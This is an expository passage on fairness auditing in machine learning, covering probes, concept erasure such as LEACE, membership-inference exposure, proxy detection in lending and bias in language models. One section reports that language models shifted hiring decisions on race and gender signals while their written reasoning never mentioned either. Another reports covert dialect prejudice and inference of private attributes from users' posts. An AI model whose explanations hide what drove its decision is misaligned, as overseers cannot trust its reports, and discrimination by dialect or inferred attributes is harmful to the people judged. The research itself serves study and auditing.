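Askari and Golnari tested whether models that encode who their patients are also expose them to one kind of attack, in which an attacker works out whether a particular patient's records were in the training data. They trained 200 small classifiers on each foundation model's representations, giving each classifier a random half of the patients. For each patient, they could then compare the outputs of classifiers trained on that patient's records with the outputs of classifiers trained without them. The larger the difference, the easier it is for an attacker to tell whether the records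 were used in training.

Patients whose race, sex or age the model encoded strongly were no more exposed than others. On CheXpert, all 72 correlations between encoding strength and exposure were within 0.035 of zero. A second dataset had six exceptions, all for age and all with the most thoroughly trained classifiers, and in each, stronger encoding went with less exposure. Erasing the attributes hardly changed exposure.

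The classifier's design mattered far more. With RAD-DINO, the attacker's AUC was 0.694 against a linear classifier and 0.907 against a larger one trained for longer, although both were about equally good at diagnosis. Patients with unusual findings were also more exposed. The three foundation models ranked in the same order for encoding and for exposure, so the two may still be linked when whole models are compared. Three models are too few to tell whether that is a coincidence, and a richer representation could cause both.

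This is reassuring only about the risk of revealing whose data was used in training. Someone who obtained the representations could still use a probe to infer a patient's sex or race, which is the risk Song and Shmatikov raised.

### Personal attributes in writing

Text also reveals attributes that its author never states. In Song and Shmatikov's experiments, a classifier trained only to estimate the age of a tweet's author encoded enough information for a probe to identify which of 151 people had written the tweet 38% of the time. A user can ask a large language model to infer such attributes without training a probe.

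In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including age, sex, income, location and place of birth. The best model, GPT-4, gave the right answer first up to 85% of the time and included it in its top three guesses up to 95% of the time. It used clues that a reader might miss, such as a remark about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that drivers make in Melbourne. Human annotators who had read the same profiles supplied the reference answers, so the experiment measured agreement with careful readers rather than with confirmed facts. Software that removed names and other obvious identifiers did not prevent the inference.

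The way people write can also be a clue to their race, which was not among the eight attributes. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared texts in African American English with texts in Standardized American English, some of which were matched in meaning. For instance, one text might contain "they be feelin too real" and its counterpart "they feel too real". They put each text into a prompt about the person who had said it, without mentioning race, and measured how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives, occupations or verdicts.

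Five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with adjectives more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in experiments. The adjectives were closest to the stereotypes from before the civil rights movement. When a prompt stated the speaker's race, the newer models responded much more favourably. Developers had apparently trained them not to express prejudice about race, but this did not carry over to dialect.

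The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. When they had to choose between life imprisonment and death for murder, they chose death for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the others. Newer models have replaced all five, so the size of these gaps may no longer be typical.

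These results do not prove that the models inferred race as a separate step. The models might have responded directly to the dialect because it appeared in prejudiced writing in their training data. The difference may not matter much to the people affected, and dialect could count as a proxy for race in either case under Hellman's causal account. But dialect is an imperfect sign of race, since many Black Americans do not use African American English and some other people do.

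A lender faces the same problem if its model reads applicants' emails or explanations of late payments. Deleting a few telltale expressions would probably not solve it. Hofmann and colleagues found that individual grammatical features, such as using "be" for habitual actions, could each evoke the stereotypes, and that the effect was stronger in texts with more of these features.

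## Whether a network uses an attribute that it encodes

A probe may be able to read applicants' race from the lender's network even if the network does not discriminate by race. The probe has its own weights, which may combine the hidden units quite differently from the way the network does. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) recovered tweeters' race, gender and age from networks trained to classify tweets. They came close to concluding that the networks used these attributes, writing that the networks' decisions "likely condition on" them.

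Suppose the last hidden layer of the lender's network has two units, h₁, which measures an applicant's debts, and h₂, which measures late payments. The network's risk score is h₁ + h₂. Members of group A average (2, 1) and members of group B average (1, 2). A probe that computes h₁ − h₂ averages 1 for A and −1 for B, so it may identify most applicants' race. But the risk score depends only on the sum, which averages 3 in both groups. The network needs both units to predict default, and a probe can read race from them only because the groups differ in their mix of debts and late payments.

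Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed how little a successful probe proves. They trained the same kind of probe to predict race from four networks, two of which had never processed a medical image:

| Network | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78–0.80 |
| Trained to detect disease in white patients only | 0.77–0.79 |
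| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77–0.79 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.67–0.75 |

A probe could predict race from the features of a network with random weights, even though such a network cannot have learned to use race. Glocker and colleagues therefore call a successful probe necessary but not sufficient evidence that a network uses race. It is necessary only if the probe is flexible enough, because a less flexible probe could miss information about race that the network uses.

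A hidden unit may also encode both an attribute and the outcome. Shoby, Palmer and Kurian (2026), in *Neuron Incidence Redistribution for Fairness in Medical Image Classification*, examined the units most active when a skin-lesion classifier predicted disease. Older and male patients activated these units more strongly than young women did, whether or not they had the disease. It is more plausible here than in the two-unit example that the network uses the attribute, because its output depends heavily on these units. However, the finding does not show whether the units respond to age or to some feature of the skin that is more common in older people.

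### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's representation of it. For comparison, they created a control task that gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels were random, a probe could predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

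| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was barely better than the linear one at the real task but far better at memorising. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the language model's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

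The lender could adapt this control by giving each employer or ZIP code a random label. If a probe learned those labels almost as well as it learned race, the representation might only preserve the employer or ZIP code, and the probe might have learned the link to race from its own training data.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because random labels can produce a trivial task that is unlike natural language and is best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probe had to work with a randomly initialised model, so this accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a different control, which shuffled the labels across whole sequences. On a parity task, its probes scored about 50% with shuffled labels and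 at least 99.97% with real ones, which rules out memorisation as the explanation. Testing whether the network's output depends on what a probe reads, however, requires changing the representation.

### Erasing an attribute and measuring the output

The simplest way to erase race is projection. The analyst averages the representations of each group and subtracts one average from the other, which gives a direction. In the two-unit example, the averages (2, 1) and (1, 2) differ by (1, −1), the direction in which h₁ rises as h₂ falls. The analyst then moves every applicant along this direction to the same position, halfway between the groups, and leaves everything else unchanged. An applicant at (3, 1) moves to (2, 2). The last step is to run the rest of the network on the edited representation:

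| Risk score | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ + h₂ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2h₁ + h₂ | 7 | 6 | −1 |

A probe would read race equally well in both networks, but only the second network's score depends on the direction that separates the groups.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that such an edit prevents every linear classifier from beating guessing if and only if it leaves every group with the same mean representation. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean. With a convex measure of error, such as log loss, the group's average error is never lower than it would be if everyone in the group received that average output. If the means are equal, every group has the same average output, so the classifier does no better than one that gives everyone the same answer. If the means differ, a linear classifier can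 always reduce log loss by using the difference.

Many edits make the means equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the representation least, measured by the average squared distance. For a representation x with mean μ, it is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The matrix W rescales the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P picks out the part of the rescaled data that is correlated with the attribute, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x. In the two-unit example, plain projection sets h₁ − h₂ to zero for everyone. If applicants with a high sum also tend to have a high difference, LEACE instead sets the difference to its best linear prediction from the sum. The applicant at (3, 1) might then move only to (2.25, 1.75). The sum has the same mean in both groups, so the predicted differences do too.

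If erasing an attribute changes a network's output, this is evidence that the network uses the attribute only if an arbitrary edit of the same size would have had less effect. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech from every layer of language models and compared the effect with that of erasing random directions. LLaMA 7B's error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so an analyst using that method would have overestimated how much the model relied on parts of speech. In BERT, erasure had the largest effect in layer 11, although probes predicted parts of speech best from earlier layers. The strength of an encoding can therefore be a poor guide to where, or how much, a network uses it.

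The effect of an edit also depends on whether the analyst retrains the classifier afterward. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which a simple classifier used to predict people's professions. They measured the typical gap, across professions, between the shares of women and men classified correctly. Erasure reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and the accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, the accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap grew back to 0.158. The test without refitting shows what the original classifier was using, while refitting shows what a new classifier could do with the remaining information.

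The gap may have returned because LEACE makes the averages for women and men equal over the whole dataset, but not necessarily among nurses or among surgeons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes this condition from a stricter one that must hold within each task label. A lender that erased race overall might similarly find it still readable among applicants who had defaulted.

### What survives erasure

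In the XOR example, both groups already have the same mean, (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE changes nothing and every applicant's group remains recoverable.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that even a linear score can still help rank applicants by group after erasure. Suppose that a hidden unit is then 0 for everyone in A, while in B it is −1 for 90% of people and 9 for the other 10%. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier trained with log loss learns nothing from the unit. But a cut-off at −0.5 would correctly classify everyone in A and 90% of B, and the AUC for ranking A above B is 0.9. The result that a linear classifier does no better than guessing after erasure holds for convex measures of error, which do not include accuracy or AUC.

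Real representations leak in similar ways, as Askari and Golnari's X-ray experiment showed for sex. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) reports a similar result for age in medical foundation models. With features from RETFound, a model for retinal images, a probe with one hidden layer recognised patients aged 60 or over with an AUC of 0.722 before LEACE and 0.721 after it. Linear probes did no better than chance after LEACE. Similarly, if an analyst erases race from an early layer of the lender's network, later layers may be able to reconstruct it.

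Adversarial training, described earlier as a form of censoring, is not limited to linear classifiers, but it may protect only against the adversary used in training, the second network that tries to predict the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg applied it to networks that classified tweets by sentiment or by whether they mentioned another user. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was close to chance, at 49.0% in one experiment where chance was 50%. They then froze the main network and trained a new attacker with the same design as the adversary on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets that neither network had been trained on.

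| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no removal | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The race labels came from an algorithm that considered authors' locations and words, so they partly measured dialect. Using larger adversaries or several at once removed somewhat more of the information, but never all of it. An adversary's failure to recover an attribute during training is therefore weak evidence that the network has erased it, and the lender should test the finished network with a newly trained attacker.

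Researchers have since developed erasure methods aimed at nonlinear classifiers in general. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns projections that match the distributions of the groups' representations, not only their means, but calls the problem largely open. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports robustness against nonlinear adversaries across several datasets and language models. It also tracks how much useful information is lost as erasure becomes more complete, and finds a better trade-off with more capable models, whose representations separate concepts more. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (October 2026) still describes earlier nonlinear methods as offering only limited guarantees. It proposes an encoder that makes the representation independent of the concept, and a decoder that can add a chosen value of the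 concept back.

Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that preventing every nonlinear adversary from recovering an attribute would damage the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could encode an attribute as a cipher encodes a message. Such an elaborate encoding is unlikely with loan data, but when one adversary fails to recover the attribute, a stronger one might still succeed.

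### Group gaps in chest X-ray models

Glocker and colleagues tried three other ways to find out whether disease models use race. The models had different error rates for different racial groups, which could be a sign that they use race. One output predicted "no finding", meaning that the patient was healthy, so a false positive was a sick patient whom the model called healthy and who might go untreated. With a threshold chosen to give a false positive rate of 20% overall, the rate among Black patients was 23% in the Stanford collection and 25% in the Boston one.

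The first method was to resample the test images so that the racial groups were equal in size and had similar ages and the same rates of disease. The false positive rates for Black patients fell to 20% and 21%, so most of the gap had come from differences between the patients in the test sets. A gap remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The models detected 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in white patients at Stanford, and 80% and 85% in Boston.

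The second method was multitask learning. They trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together, reasoning that if race helped to detect disease, learning to recognise it should improve disease detection. Disease detection performance hardly changed. They acknowledge that a network that already inferred race would also gain nothing. However, the multitask network recognised race much better than a probe on the ordinary disease model did, by about 0.17 in AUC, so the disease model had evidently not encoded race as strongly as it could have.

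Finally, they inspected the features directly. A network has 1,024 last-layer features, too many to plot, so they used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the features vary most. In the disease model, the first direction separated sick patients from healthy ones, with no obvious pattern by race or sex. In the multitask network, sex dominated the first direction, disease dominated the second, and race appeared mainly in the third and fourth. This resembles the two-unit example, where race is readable in a direction the score does not use. However, the disease model's output for effusion was shifted for Black patients, and a weak dependence on race might not show in such plots. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence of use but did not claim to have ruled it out.

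A gap in error rates between groups may also come from the decision threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models, each a simple classifier fitted to the features of one of nine public networks. If one group's scores are higher overall, a shared threshold produces more false alarms in that group and usually fewer missed diagnoses, even if the model ranks sick patients above healthy ones equally well in every group.

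| | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant racial gap in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant racial gap in false positives | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap, false positives per 100 images without the finding | 12 | 6 |

When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from all hospitals, 40 models did show a significant racial gap in AUC. The mix of racial groups differed between hospitals, so differences between hospitals may explain part of that gap. Gaps in false positives were about as large when the training data were balanced by race, and even when the feature network had random weights. The result in the first row is less conclusive because the groups were small. In Boston, the median gap in AUC was 0.060, but a typical model needed a gap of about 0.082 to be significant, even before correction for multiple tests.

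These results suggest that a hospital should examine its thresholds before retraining a model, although Lotfinia and colleagues did not test any change to the thresholds. The results do not show why the scores differ. A model could use race directly and still have equal AUCs across groups. If it inferred race and added the same amount to every Black patient's score, the order of patients within each group would not change, so each group's AUC would stay the same while the false positive rates diverged. The random network does not rule out direct use of race either, because the classifier fitted to its features could still use any information about race that they preserved.

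### Separating a shortcut from shared biology

The effects of erasure can also be hard to interpret in medicine. For example, ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, the part of the eye where the optic nerve begins. If erasing age makes a model worse at detecting glaucoma, the model may have been treating older-looking eyes as diseased, which Sharma calls a shortcut. Or the erasure may have removed signs of glaucoma that resemble signs of age, which Sharma calls an overlap.

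A shortcut works only while age predicts the diagnosis, so Sharma's test pairs each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Among these pairs, age and sex barely predict who is ill. The test then retrains a simple disease classifier on the pairs, with and without erasure. Erasure should no longer reduce performance if the model relied on a shortcut, but it should still do so if there is an overlap.

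Removing any two directions can do some damage, so the test also erases directions computed after randomly reassigning age and sex among the patients. Only the loss beyond this baseline counts, averaged over 20 random pairings. Sharma applied the test to six foundation models, three for each diagnosis:

| Diagnosis and data | Drop in AUC, all patients | Excess drop, matched on age | Excess drop, matched on age and sex |
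|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.032–0.090 | None | Not tested |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.008–0.022 | Up to 0.008 | Under 0.001 |
| Enlarged heart, X-rays | Up to 0.026 | 0.002–0.008 | Under 0.001 |
| Pleural effusion, X-rays | 0.013–0.022 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |

Erasure alone would have suggested a dependence on demographics in all 12 combinations of model and diagnosis. Matching on age alone would have suggested an overlap in four of them, but the losses in those four disappeared after matching on sex as well. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all 12.

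Tests with known answers partly support the method. Choosing younger healthy patients, which made age more predictive of glaucoma, nearly doubled the drop in performance from erasing age in all patients but hardly changed the result after matching. When Sharma shifted the X-ray features of patients with enlarged hearts by half a standard deviation in the direction of age, the test measured an excess drop of 0.024. The same shift in the ODIR-5K data produced an excess drop of only 0.007, although erasure reduced performance by 0.125 in all patients, because the classifier recovered much of the lost signal from related directions. The test also gave false positives of up to 0.005 for one model, so it could miss a moderate overlap. The PAPILA result is based on 79 pairs matched only on age.

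The study also gives direct evidence that how much a network uses an attribute need not match how strongly it encodes it. On PAPILA, the general-purpose model DINOv2 encoded age less strongly than RETFound did, yet erasing age and sex reduced its performance more, by 0.090 compared with 0.057 for RETFound. Further training of RETFound on the same data left its accuracy at detecting glaucoma unchanged but nearly doubled the correlation between its glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes, from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. A lender that tested a network and then adapted it to the lender's own loans would therefore need to test it again.

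### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

An auditor can change only the name on a résumé to test more directly whether a language model uses the candidate's race or gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) did this with commercial and open models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemma-3. In simple prompts, an instruction to avoid bias kept racial and gender differences in interview rates near zero. When the prompts included a company's name, location and description of its culture, or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points despite the instruction. The differences consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

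The models' written explanations did not reveal this. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Removing names would not have eliminated the bias. On anonymous résumés, open models favoured members of alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

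Karvonen and Marks then edited the open models' representations. They ran prompts that differed in the race signalled by a name, averaged the representations for each group at every layer, and took the difference between the averages. After dividing each component by its standard deviation, they scaled the result to a direction u of length 1. They also found the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along u. Whenever the model processed a résumé, they replaced each representation v with

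v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

which moves it to the midpoint and leaves the other directions alone. They did this at every layer and every word or word fragment, for both race and gender.

The edit reduced differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and typically below 1. It also worked for the colleges, although the directions came from separate artificial prompts that used names. A college can signal prestige or region as well as race, so this is the best evidence that the models had inferred race from the college and used the inference. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit is unlikely to have worked by disrupting decisions in general. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two versions of Gemma-3. Setting the directions to zero instead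 left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025), which removed about half of the racial bias from two smaller models but generalised poorly to differently worded prompts. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, so the sizes of the biases may have changed, but the mathematics of the edit applies to any network. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a direction in this way is a special case of LEACE, for data with a mean of zero, equal variance in every direction and no correlations. Real representations seldom meet these conditions, so the edit may leave some linear information about race behind.

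Even if the output had not changed after such an edit, the model might still have used race, because other directions can carry the same information. *Refit the Probe* makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

### When the attribute is a cause of the outcome

Age raises the risk of glaucoma, so a model that estimated patients' ages and gave older people higher scores would predict better even in representative data. Under Sharma's test, this would still count as a shortcut, because matching removes every association between age and diagnosis, whether it comes from biology or from how researchers chose the participants. In PAPILA, the association came partly from selection, since the healthy volunteers were younger than the patients. The test can show that a model predicts better by using age, but whether it should use age is a medical and ethical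 question. A doctor might reasonably consider a patient's age, though healthy older patients would then get more false alarms.

In lending, race can affect repayment through income. The income-only model described earlier gave people with high incomes a 5% risk of default and people with low incomes 20%. Suppose that its representation is a single unit, equal to 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and that the two racial groups are equal in size. The unit averages 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B. The only linear edit that makes these averages equal is to give everyone the same value, after which everyone's predicted risk is 10.25%. Erasing race therefore changes every score, even though race predicts nothing here once income is known. It would be wrong to take this change as proof that the model inferred race.

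In a larger network, the lender could hold income fixed and erase only the remaining differences between racial groups. This would test whether race affects the scores other than through income. But the lender must first decide that race may legitimately affect the scores through income, and, as Hellman objected, the lender can't determine that from a causal graph.

Some causes of default will be missing from the data, such as the family support that Coots and colleagues mentioned. If that support differs by race, one combination of hidden units might track both. Editing the combination would show how much the scores depend on it, but not whether it predicts default because it tracks race or because it tracks family support. The edit also would not show what score an applicant would have received if she had been of another race, because her income, address and family's wealth might then have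 differed too. To separate race from family support, the lender would need to ask some borrowers about that support and check whether race still predicted default among those with similar answers.

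## Auditing inputs, combinations and missing group labels

Probes and erasure require access to a network's inner layers and data on applicants' race. Many auditors have neither. Some have only a table of inputs, others can run the model but not inspect its layers, and most have to estimate race from names and addresses.

### Screening one input at a time

The simplest audit checks how closely each input correlates with race and removes those that correlate too closely, without using the model. Nirek Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, cites a study of how lenders do this. They frequently combine a reviewer's judgment with ad hoc statistics, and often keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables".

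The usual statistics are correlation, AUC and mutual information. All three measure an average link to race and can miss a single revealing value. Sharma's test looks for the most revealing value instead. The auditor splits a numerical input into regions, such as ten equally large bins, and treats each category of any other input as a region of its own. The test flags the input if, in any region, the share of people who belong to a particular group is at least

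T = Bπ/(1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants and B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires. A region provides evidence of strength 10 if group members are ten times as likely as other people to fall in it. For a group that makes up 13% of applicants, the odds that a random applicant belongs to it are 0.13/0.87, or about 0.15. Evidence of strength 10 raises these odds to about 1.5, or a share of 60%. With B = 10, the test would therefore flag a ZIP code where 60% of applicants belong to the group, but not one where 50% do.

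A fixed cut-off would treat groups unequally. A cut-off of 95% requires evidence of strength 19 for a group with half the population, about 614 for one with 3%, and less than 5 for one with 80%. Fixing B avoids this, but choosing B still requires judgment. Sharma uses 19 in most experiments and 3 in one, which would put the threshold for the 13% group at 74% or 31%. Reviewers could compare B with the evidence provided by inputs they already accept despite differences between groups, such as credit scores.

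Sharma tried the test on three artificial inputs. In each, 91% of people in the most revealing region belonged to the group, compared with 20% of the population. The first input rose steadily with the chance of membership, the second had a cluster of members in the middle of its range, and the third was a yes-or-no fact true of only 1% of people. With B = 19, the threshold was 0.83.

| Input | Highest group share, as measured | AUC | Correlation | Mutual information |
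|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.263 |
| Pocket in the middle | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.126 |
| Rare value | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.012 |

A screen based on AUC would have caught the first input and missed the other two. Sharma's test is less reliable near its threshold. When the true share was exactly 83%, the measured shares averaged 74% to 81%, so many such inputs would pass.

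On the Adult data, the test flagged "husband" for men and "wife" for women. It also flagged China, Vietnam and the Philippines as countries of origin for Asians and Pacific Islanders. The United States ranked higher than all three by mutual information, although only 1% of people from there belonged to the group, because mutual information also counts a value as informative when it makes people less likely to belong. Sharma left out Cambodia and Laos, which also exceeded the threshold, because each had fewer than 30 records.

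Combinations that reveal group membership can pass any screen of this kind. In the XOR example, every value of either input contains the same mix of groups as the whole population, so each input has an evidence strength of 1, meaning no evidence. Many weak clues can also pass. When 100 independent inputs each differed slightly between two groups, their sum separated the groups with an AUC of 0.92. But the top tenth of any one input is only about 1.4 times as common in group B as in group A, which would not trigger the test even with B = 3.

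Sharma acknowledges this and expects lenders to handle complex proxies by testing for disparate impact. But US lenders have had less legal reason to run these tests since the CFPB dropped disparate impact.

An auditor could extend the screen to pairs by treating each combination of values as a region. Two of the four regions in the XOR example contain only members of group B, so the test would flag the pair. The size of the dataset limits this approach. With ten bins per input, a pair has 100 regions and a triple has 1,000, so 50,000 applicants would average 500 per region for pairs but only 50 for triples. Testing hundreds of thousands of pairs would also produce many false alarms by chance. Training a flexible classifier to predict race from all the inputs avoids testing each combination separately, but it does not show which combination reveals race or whether the lender's model uses it.

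### Adjusting an input instead of removing it

Lenders typically remove an input they identify as a proxy, and lose whatever it contributed to accuracy. Sharma proposes adjusting the input instead. A second model, the adjuster, uses each applicant's other inputs to compute a correction, which the lender adds to the flagged input. Training the adjuster lowers the highest group share in any region and penalises large corrections. Group labels are required only during training.

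In a test on California census data, 29% of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the category "some other race alone", compared with 12% of people overall, so education counted as a proxy with B = 3. Removing education lowered the AUC for predicting who earned more than $50,000 from 0.896 to 0.887. One adjuster cut the highest group share to 16% and preserved 77% of the accuracy that would be lost by removing education. Adding enough random noise to cut the share to 15% made education useless for the prediction.

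The adjustment has a serious weakness as a safeguard because a flexible model could undo it. The model still receives the other inputs, and the correction is a fixed function of them, so the model could compute the correction, subtract it and recover the original value for education. Together, the adjusted input and the other inputs contain exactly as much information about race as the original inputs did. The adjuster has replaced a simple proxy with a complex one, which may partly explain why so much accuracy survives.

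Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research, has applied for patents on some of the methods, and could benefit if regulators accepted adjusted inputs. The threshold formula is simple enough for anyone to check, but independent tests of the adjuster would be valuable.

### Running the model on altered inputs

An auditor who can run a model without seeing its internals can measure how its outputs respond to altered inputs. In 2016, Adler and colleagues proposed using this approach to measure the indirect influence of a protected attribute. Their method obscures any information about the attribute in the other inputs, runs the model on the altered inputs, and uses the loss of accuracy as a measure of the attribute's influence.

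Datta and colleagues point out that this approach assumes the chosen algorithms can learn how the attribute relates to the other inputs. If the algorithms miss a combination, it will remain in the altered data, and the model can still use it. For instance, a procedure that altered each column separately would leave the XOR pair unchanged, because neither column on its own differs between the groups.

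Accuracy can also be a poor measure of influence. In the earlier example of a model that inferred race, people who looked like members of group B had a default risk of 19% and everyone else had 11%. Removing the inference would give everyone 13%. If the auditor counted a risk above 50% as a prediction of default, the model would predict repayment for everyone with or without the inference, and its accuracy would stay at 87%. The measured influence would be zero, even though the inference changed every applicant's score. The auditor should therefore also record changes in the scores.

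Comparing approval rates between racial groups is easier still, but equal rates do not rule out a proxy. Datta and colleagues illustrate this with four decision trees that approve loans through a short series of tests. In a simplified version, there are four ZIP codes with equal populations, two entirely white and two entirely Black, and half of each racial group is very interested in a loan.

| Whom the bank approves | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Does it use race or a proxy? |
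|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 100% | 0% | Yes, directly |
| Applicants from the two white ZIP codes | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Applicants from one white and one Black ZIP code | 50% | 50% | No |
| Very interested applicants from white ZIP codes, less interested ones from Black ZIP codes | 50% | 50% | Yes |

The last tree shows the masked case. The bank offers loans to Black applicants who are unlikely to accept them, which hides its preference for white applicants. An auditor who looked only at very interested applicants would see that the bank approves all the white ones and none of the Black ones. With several hundred inputs, though, the auditor would not know which group of applicants to examine.

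### Finding a proxy inside the model

Datta and colleagues therefore look for proxies among a model's intermediate results. They say a model has proxy use if one of these results is associated with the protected attribute and influences the output. In the masked tree, the answer to the question "Is this a white ZIP code?" meets both conditions.

They measure influence by replacing one person's intermediate result with that of another person chosen at random, and recording how often the output changes. In the masked tree, the replacement differs from the original half the time and always changes the decision when it does, so the influence is 0.5. Their measure of association between an intermediate result X and the attribute Z is

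1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X))/H(X, Z)

H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, H(Z|X) is the reverse, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. X and Z must each predict the other, so using ZIP codes does not by itself count as using race. The third tree's test, whether the applicant lives in either of the chosen ZIP codes, has an association of 0 with race. The full ZIP code has an association of 0.5, because knowing race still leaves two possible ZIP codes. With 1,000 ZIP codes of equal population, half entirely Black and half entirely white, the association would fall to 0.10.

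This definition depends on how a model computes its output, not only on the output itself. Datta and colleagues proved that any definition must do so if it meets four plausible conditions. First, a model that depends directly on race uses race. Second, replacing an input with a perfect prediction of it does not change whether a model uses race. Third, adding or removing an input that the model ignores does not change whether it uses race. Fourth, a model whose inputs are all independent of race does not use race.

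*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper by the same five researchers, gives the proof. Let Z be race, coded as 0 or 1, let X be a coin flip, and let Y be the XOR of X and Z. A model that outputs the XOR of Y and Z depends directly on race, so it uses race. Y can be computed from X and Z, so the model must still count as using race if it receives X instead of Y and computes Y itself. But XORing X with Z twice gives X, so the output no longer depends on Z and the analyst can remove Z from the inputs. The remaining model outputs a coin flip that is independent of race, so it cannot be using race. The four conditions therefore contradict one another for any definition that considers only inputs and outputs.

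Examining intermediate results avoids the contradiction, but two models that give every applicant the same score can then receive different verdicts because they compute it differently. An applicant might reasonably object that only the score affects her. But how a model computes the score may matter to a court trying to decide why a lender rejected someone.

### What the search found

The detection algorithm goes through every expression in the model's program, computes its association and influence, and reports those above chosen thresholds. It finds every proxy that meets the definition, but the definition does not cover all indirect discrimination. The researchers applied it to decision trees, linear models and a few other simple types of model.

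In one experiment, researchers trained a decision tree on the Adult data to predict income, withheld marital status and searched for proxies for it. They found a strong one in the column for relationship to the householder. When they removed that column and retrained the tree, the new tree contained a more complex proxy, which combined being 31 or younger, sex, and a limit on capital losses. Its association and influence were both about 0.1.

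The algorithm can also repair a tree by replacing part of a flagged expression with a constant, with the smallest possible loss of accuracy. To test both steps, the researchers hid a tree that predicted students' alcohol use at random places inside a tree that predicted their grades. The algorithm found the hidden tree every time, as their theorem guarantees. Repairs changed more of the predictions when the hidden proxy had more influence.

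Datta and colleagues also examined the promotion rules behind *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about firefighters in New Haven. The association with race was 0.051 for the lieutenant promotion rules and 0.060 for the captain promotion rules, but only 0.044 for the combined procedure. The difference is modest, but an auditor who examined only the overall outcome would have underestimated the association in both parts.

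A person still has to decide which proxies are acceptable. In a model of students' grades, studying very little was a proxy for alcohol use, but the researchers considered it legitimate because study time obviously affects grades. In a model of contraceptive use in Indonesia, low education was a proxy for religion, and the researchers found this potentially concerning. The lender has to make the same judgment about income.

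### Proxies spread over a linear model

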